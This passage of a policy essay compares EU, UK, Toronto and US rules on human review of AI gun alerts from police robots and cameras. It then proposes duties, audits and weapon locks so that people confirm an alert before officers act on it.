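*SCHUFA* is not a direct precedent for police, because it interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation, which generally does not cover police work on crime. The credit score also described a person, while a gun alert describes an object in someone's hand. But Article 11 has similar wording, and a court could ask how strongly the police draw on alerts. If they send armed officers almost every time the software flags a gun, the software is in effect making the decision. The police have a better case if reviewers dismiss half the alerts after checking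 other evidence, but they would need a record of those dismissals to prove it.

The court had already required more than a formal human check in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about software that screens airline passengers. Human review had found at least five out of six of the software's matches in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong. The court ruled that a person must review each match individually and that member states must give reviewers clear criteria. An instruction to "approve or reject" would be unlikely to count as clear criteria for checking a gun alert.

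### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Its police provisions cover decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can issue more detailed rules.

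A reviewer who approved every alert within two seconds would probably fail this test, and one who watched live video and could cancel the response would probably pass. The result is less clear for a reviewer who looks carefully at a picture too blurred to judge.

If nobody was meaningfully involved in a decision, police must normally inform the person affected and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention. Police can skip these safeguards for reasons such as public security if they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. Reconsidering can help someone whom software has wrongly put on a watchlist, but it is much less useful to the man in the car park, because he needs a person to check the alert before officers aim at him.

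According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The proposal includes human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks, which would all be useful for police alerts. But Burnham's warning concerned AI that improves itself without human direction, and a general promise of human control would not establish how long a police reviewer needs to check an alert.

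### Toronto's ban on systems without a human in the loop

Toronto's rules fit threat alerts better. The Toronto Police Services Board's policy *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2022, amended in 2024) requires a qualified person to confirm the software's output before anyone acts on it. That person must be able to compare the output with the data behind it. A dispatcher who receives only the words "man with a gun" cannot make that comparison. A system that sends an alert after 20 seconds unless somebody cancels it also fails the policy, because the alert can go out without anyone confirming it.

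The board classifies any application without a qualified person to review its output as an extreme risk, and police may not adopt it. A gun alert that a qualified person reviewed would probably still be high-risk, because it suggests where to send police and nobody can fully explain how the software reached its result. The police would need the board's approval and would have to submit evidence of accuracy, the results of public consultation and a plan for reducing risks. They would then have to monitor the system until two years after full deployment. These requirements are close to Green's institutional oversight.

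The policy also classifies a system as at least moderate risk if the person in the loop may have difficulty noticing its mistakes. Even a moderate-risk system needs the board's approval.

The policy bans AI that could slow an operator's reaction when lives are at risk. This is sensible, but it could conflict with the requirement for human confirmation, since checking an alert takes time even when the gun is real. The board could resolve the conflict by waiving confirmation when police have other evidence of danger, such as the sound of shots.

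Under the policy, police staff are accountable for every decision they make, including those made with AI. This is fair if they had the means to make a good decision, but a badly informed reviewer could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's errors. The board also requires the organisation to make its use of AI transparent and open to audit, which reduces that risk.

A good policy does not guarantee that police will carry it out. Since 2022, the board has required staff to be trained before they use new AI tools. In May 2026, the Toronto Auditor General's *Audit of the Toronto Police Service's Information Technology Governance* still urged police to roll out training on AI tools promptly.

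Ontario has no common framework, so other cities in the province have written their own rules, according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*. London, Ontario, requires "meaningful human oversight" and an annual report on compliance and risk. The Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Policy* requires clearly defined roles and a human in the loop. A term such as "meaningful" leaves police more room for interpretation than Toronto's requirement to compare the output with the original data.

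| | AI Act, if high-risk | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | UK Act, police provisions | Toronto policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop the process | Yes | A right to human intervention, if the law allows an automated decision | Probably implied by "meaningful" | Yes; a person must confirm first |
| Enough information | Must understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Not specified | Probably implied by "meaningful" | Must be able to compare output with input |
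| Enough time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Training | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Record | Automatic logs, normally for at least six months | Not specified | Not specified | Use must be auditable |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for review. The same minimum for every alert would work poorly, because a clear picture of a phone might take two seconds to judge and a blurred one might need a second camera. A better rule would forbid police from treating an alert as confirmed when the reviewer has run out of time.

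### US rules on armed robots and drones

In the United States, legislators have paid more attention to weapons than to alerts. Isaacs and colleagues report that federal aviation rules prohibit armed drones. They found that 20 states regulated police drones in 2023, nearly all by requiring warrants to collect some kinds of evidence. Seven states addressed weapons on drones, and only two addressed face recognition.

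Ground robots have fewer rules. A 2021 California law requires police to get their local elected body's approval for a policy on military equipment, including remotely piloted ground vehicles. San Francisco's brief decision to allow lethal robots was part of that process. A Massachusetts bill to ban armed robots failed despite support from the robot maker Boston Dynamics. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill, arguing that police sometimes need remotely operated robots for less-lethal force, as Governing reports. A New York bill would also ban unarmed police robots that could cause injury.

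These measures would not require anyone to check a robot's gun alert. A 2025 Montana law comes closer, because it requires a person in a responsible position to review certain government AI recommendations and decisions that could affect people's rights. Since 2024, Maryland has forbidden police to rely on a facial recognition match alone for probable cause. Extending Maryland's rule to gun alerts would make police look for other evidence before an arrest, but it would not necessarily stop them from drawing their guns.

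A 2025 California law requires police who use AI to write reports to keep the software's first draft along with the officer's final report. If police also had to keep a robot's original alert and every later version, investigators could see whether "possible firearm" had become "man with a gun" before the alert reached the officer.

### Safeguards for police robots

Isaacs and colleagues want elected bodies to approve police robots and to define each approval narrowly, so that police would need new approval when a robot gained important new abilities. For example, a city that had approved a patrol robot with an ordinary camera might have to vote again before police added gun detection through a software update. The researchers admit that legislation is slow and that requiring approval from both state and local bodies may be too burdensome.

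They also want police to publish data on whether robots achieve their stated goals. One option they suggest is to record video throughout each deployment and delete it after a set period unless it relates to an investigation. For threat alerts, the published data should include how many alerts were false and how many of those reviewers caught. Otherwise, a vendor could publicise a fall in crime without anyone knowing how many innocent people the police had stopped.

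Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for never arming police robots. If a legislature allowed it anyway, the weapon should stay locked until a supervisor had approved its use and certified that it met the rules. An independent body would review each use of force and publish the results. A lock is more reliable than an instruction because an impatient operator cannot ignore it. Dispatch software could have a similar lock that stopped anyone from sending an alert as a confirmed gun before recording what they had checked.

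They also propose that vendors be able to disable or take back robots that police misuse. This might stop abuse faster than a lawsuit. But it would also let a private company switch off police equipment during an emergency, so a public regulator should decide when a vendor may do this.

### Duties to assign before deployment

A police force does not have to wait for new laws. Before it uses a robot's alerts, it could give these duties to named people, with a deputy for each:

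- A commander sets the alert threshold and records how many unarmed people the force expects to confront for each gun it finds.
- An evaluator independent of the vendor tests the software and its reviewers together at the places the robot will patrol, and repeats the tests after major updates.
- A shift supervisor can see the robot's live video and cancel an alert at any time.
- A dispatcher tells everyone who received the alert about a cancellation, and gets a reply from each officer already on the way.
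- An auditor checks samples of approved alerts, dismissed alerts and video that produced no alert, and publishes the results.
- A deputy chief can suspend the alerts, and must do so if errors exceed a limit that the force set in advance.

Requiring a reply could have exposed the missed cancellation at Kenwood without making the software any more accurate.

The most serious objection to these checks is that they could delay the response to a real gunman. Police can avoid much of the delay by sending officers immediately and checking the alert while the officers travel. In Chula Vista, drones reached the most urgent calls in 3.9 minutes on average and ground units in 6.3, according to records that Isaacs and colleagues cite. An operator could use the 2.4 minutes between them to look at the man and the object from another angle. This works less well at a school with an officer already in the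 building, who might reach the man before the check is finished. The officer could start moving people to safety during the check, but if the gun is real, people might still die because the officer waited.

The duties also cost money, so small departments might have to share supervisors and auditors, and a shared supervisor would know each site less well. Checks can save money too, since Chula Vista's drone operators resolved nearly a quarter of calls without sending a ground unit. But those calls came from the public, and a robot that produces many false alerts could create more work than it saves.

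Police lawyers might object to recording how often alerts are wrong. If an audit shows that most gun alerts are false and the force keeps acting on them, an injured person can use the audit as evidence that the force knew about the danger. A force that never measures its errors might be harder to sue. Legislators could remove this advantage by requiring audits.

Some forces will not be able to afford enough people to check the alerts. They could turn off the robot's gun alerts and still use it as a camera.
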